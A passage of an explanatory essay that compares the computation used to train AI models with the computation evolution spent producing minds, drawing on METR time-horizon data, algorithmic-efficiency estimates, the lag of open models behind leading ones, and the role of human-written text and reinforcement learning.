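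A training run is much closer in size to a single upbringing. Simulating the first 20 years of a human brain with very simple neurons would take about 6 × 10^22 operations, so a training run of 10^26 operations would cover about 1,600 upbringings. With electrically realistic neurons, it would cover about one.

### What the models can do

The nonprofit evaluator METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon on METR's tasks, most of which involve software, now doubles about every 3.6 months.

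The doubling time is more certain than the horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

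Models have also solved problems that no person had solved. The mathematics blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* reported that in December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. Mathematicians had wondered for decades whether every bounded linear transformation of a certain infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller, nonzero part of that space into itself. Claude constructed a transformation that doesn't. An unreleased model found the argument, and Kaplan's limit applies only to released models, so we can't say what this result cost.

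Ability is still uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that by October its agents could complete 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. So 10^26 operations haven't produced a complete substitute for a human researcher, though they have produced far more general ability than someone would expect if they thought a developer needed as much computation as evolution used.

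### How fast the price falls

The computation needed for a given level of ability keeps falling. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale by combining their scores on 38 tests. They then assumed that a model's capability, C, depends on its training compute, F, as follows:

C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is the gain from more computation and b is the quality of the algorithms. Ho and colleagues estimated k from families of Llama models, which Meta trained in different sizes by the same recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed to reach a fixed level of capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

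e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 5 × 10^23 in three years. But the three Llama families gave yearly factors of 4, 5 and 20, and the full range of uncertainty is 1 (no improvement) to 50.

CNAS, a Washington think tank, had earlier projected that the cost of training a model of given ability would fall about a thousandfold in five years, or fourfold a year, including the effect of cheaper chips. Ho and colleagues' central estimate would give a drop nearly eight times as large from algorithms alone.

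Better algorithms also seem to explain most of the recent growth in ability. Kaplan writes that they have dominated this growth, and *My picture of the present in AI* puts their share of AI progress at perhaps 60 to 80%. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, used less computation in its first stage of training than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Earlier GPT models had each used roughly a hundred times as much as the one before.

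### The cost of coming second

Other developers have matched each leading model fairly quickly. The best evidence comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download. In December 2026, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The research group Epoch AI also finds an average lag of three months.

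These figures probably understate how far behind the followers are. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which developers can't prepare for. The leading companies also have stronger models that they haven't released. Still, the lag is short, and it used to be longer. By SemiAnalysis's scores, open models took about 16 months to match GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in March 2023, but only about seven to match GPT-4o.

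At Ho and colleagues' central rate, the computation needed to match a given model falls by a factor of six each year. A follower that waits nine months and learns of every improvement made in the meantime would therefore need about a quarter of the leader's computation (6^0.75 ≈ 3.8). Followers can also read published research, hire people who have done the work before and train on a stronger model's answers.

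Animals can do almost none of this. A crow can't acquire the genes behind an ape's brain, however useful they would be, so every lineage that evolves intelligence separately has to go through the evolutionary search itself. Chimpanzees have acquired none of the changes that made human brains different, despite sharing the planet with human ancestors for six million years.

This is another explanation for the absence of rivals, which Yudkowsky took as evidence of strong returns to intelligence. A lead can last for millions of years because no other species can copy the leader, even if each improvement is worth less than the last. It also means we can learn little from the rarity of intelligence in nature about how rare it will be among machines, because once one developer has found a design, the next can copy it for much less money.

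### What the operation count leaves out

The 10^26 figure covers training a model, but not the experiments that taught researchers how to train it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of how the two main inputs to research combine:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If a company doubles its research labour without adding computation for experiments, progress becomes only 1.46 times as fast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributes about 80% of the past year's acceleration at Anthropic to AI. Tadepalli puts the share below half, because the company would also have had good reason to expand its research compute.

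But the compute used for experiments can't close a gap of 15 orders of magnitude. Transformer cites an estimate that a training run of 10^27 operations would have occupied about half of OpenAI's chips for three months in early 2025. At that rate, all of its chips would have done about 8 × 10^27 operations in a year. Even if we counted a hundred such years toward a single model, they would total 8 × 10^29 operations, more than 11 orders of magnitude below the lowest figure for evolution.

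The cost looks very different when measured in money. Epoch AI reports that capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion, and the chips also depend on decades of work by physicists and engineers, which no count of operations includes. But the estimate for evolution is incomplete too. Shulman and Bostrom counted only the activity of neurons. They left out the animals' bodies and the physical world that tested them, which evolution did not have to simulate.

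Training compute also excludes the resources needed to run a model. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, shows that agents can solve harder tasks when evaluators let them use more computation. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October 2026, and the heaviest tenth used at least $23,000 worth. A human brain needs about 270 kilocalories a day. These figures aren't directly comparable, because prices don't measure energy use and one researcher may direct many agents at once. Still, general ability could take a lot of resources to run even if it took few to find.

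### The debt to human text

A more serious objection is that language models learn from what people have written. Evolution produced minds without any examples to copy, and people then spent thousands of years working out and recording what they know. Developers can use the results while doing almost none of that work themselves.

Models need an enormous amount of this text. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion fragments, or roughly 11 trillion words. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that a child meets at most 100 million words by the age of 13. Llama 3.1 was trained on about 100,000 times as many. Some of the resources evolution used went into producing a brain that can learn a language from so few words, and engineers haven't matched that. Their models have reached similar abilities with a method that works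 only when there is a vast supply of text.

We can roughly estimate how much thinking went into that supply from Shulman and Bostrom's figure for very simple neurons, which gives 10^14 operations per second for a brain with 10^11 neurons. The estimate for writing assumes each word took one second of thought, and the estimate for all of humanity assumes 10^11 people who lived 30 years on average.

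| Process | Operations |
|---|---|
| Training most 2026 Claude models | under 10^26 |
| Writing 10 trillion words | 10^27 |
| All the thinking people have ever done | 10^34 |
| All nervous systems over a billion years | 3 × 10^44 |

Even if we counted the computation behind every thought anyone has ever had as part of a language model's training, the total would be ten orders of magnitude below the computation needed to rerun evolution. The table can't settle the objection, though, because the people who did the thinking had brains that were already the product of evolution. How much of evolution's computation we should also count depends on how much of its result reaches the model through the text.

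Engineers had to find their own learning method, because text doesn't contain the brain's wiring or its method of learning. Without one, the text would have been useless, just as growing up around human speech doesn't teach apes to speak. But text contains many examples of people explaining, planning and correcting themselves. A network that learns to predict text has to imitate the results of human thought, which is a much easier target than survival in the wild.

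Language model developers are therefore followers too, in roughly the same position towards human minds as a company that trains its model on a stronger model's answers. Their 10^26 operations partly reflect the compute needed to catch up with an intelligence that already existed, and discovering one from nothing could take far more. This matters a great deal for guessing how often intelligence arises on other planets, but less for forecasting AI, because the human-written text already exists and every future developer can use it.

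### Learning without human examples

Reinforcement learning weakens the objection because it rewards a model for results rather than for imitating people. In 2025 the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *How Does Claude 4 Think?*, that reinforcement learning had finally worked in language models and could bring them to expert level with the right feedback. At the time, he thought this had been shown conclusively only in mathematics and competitive programming.

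Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models shows how much it can add. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. The capability score combines results from many tests of the finished model. The Chinese technology site IT之家 published the figures in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
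| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text almost equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 predicts text best of the four but scores well below o3. So most of the difference must come from training after the first stage, and Kaplan attributes it to large-scale reinforcement learning.

New mathematics is further evidence that models can go beyond the text they were trained on. No book contained a solution to the invariant subspace problem, so Claude couldn't have copied one. It did use methods and definitions that earlier mathematicians had developed, but every human mathematician does the same, and nobody who grew up without books or teachers would have solved the problem. If relying on inherited culture disqualifies Claude's result, it also disqualifies most human achievements.

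But o3 and Claude both learned from text before reinforcement learning began. A model that starts with random weights would almost never produce a correct proof by chance, so reinforcement learning would have almost nothing to reward. In o3 and Claude, it extended abilities that came from human writing, so we can't tell from these results how much training it would take to produce those abilities without that writing.

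An engineered search can find great skill quickly through self-play, without human examples. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, starting from random moves and given only the rules. Within a day of training it played all three at a superhuman level. However, people had supplied the rules and a clear definition of winning, and AlphaZero could only play those games.

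Models are weaker at tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically, and most tasks in life are of this kind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

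Directly measuring what it takes to develop general ability from scratch would require a system that learned without any human text, in a world rich enough to reward many kinds of skill. Apparently, no published system has reached general ability that way. The developer would also need computing power to simulate the world. Shulman and Bostrom thought an artificial environment designed to reward reasoning could take much less computation than a copy of nature, but a sceptic could reply that only something close to nature would do, and an exact physical copy would be far beyond any computer.
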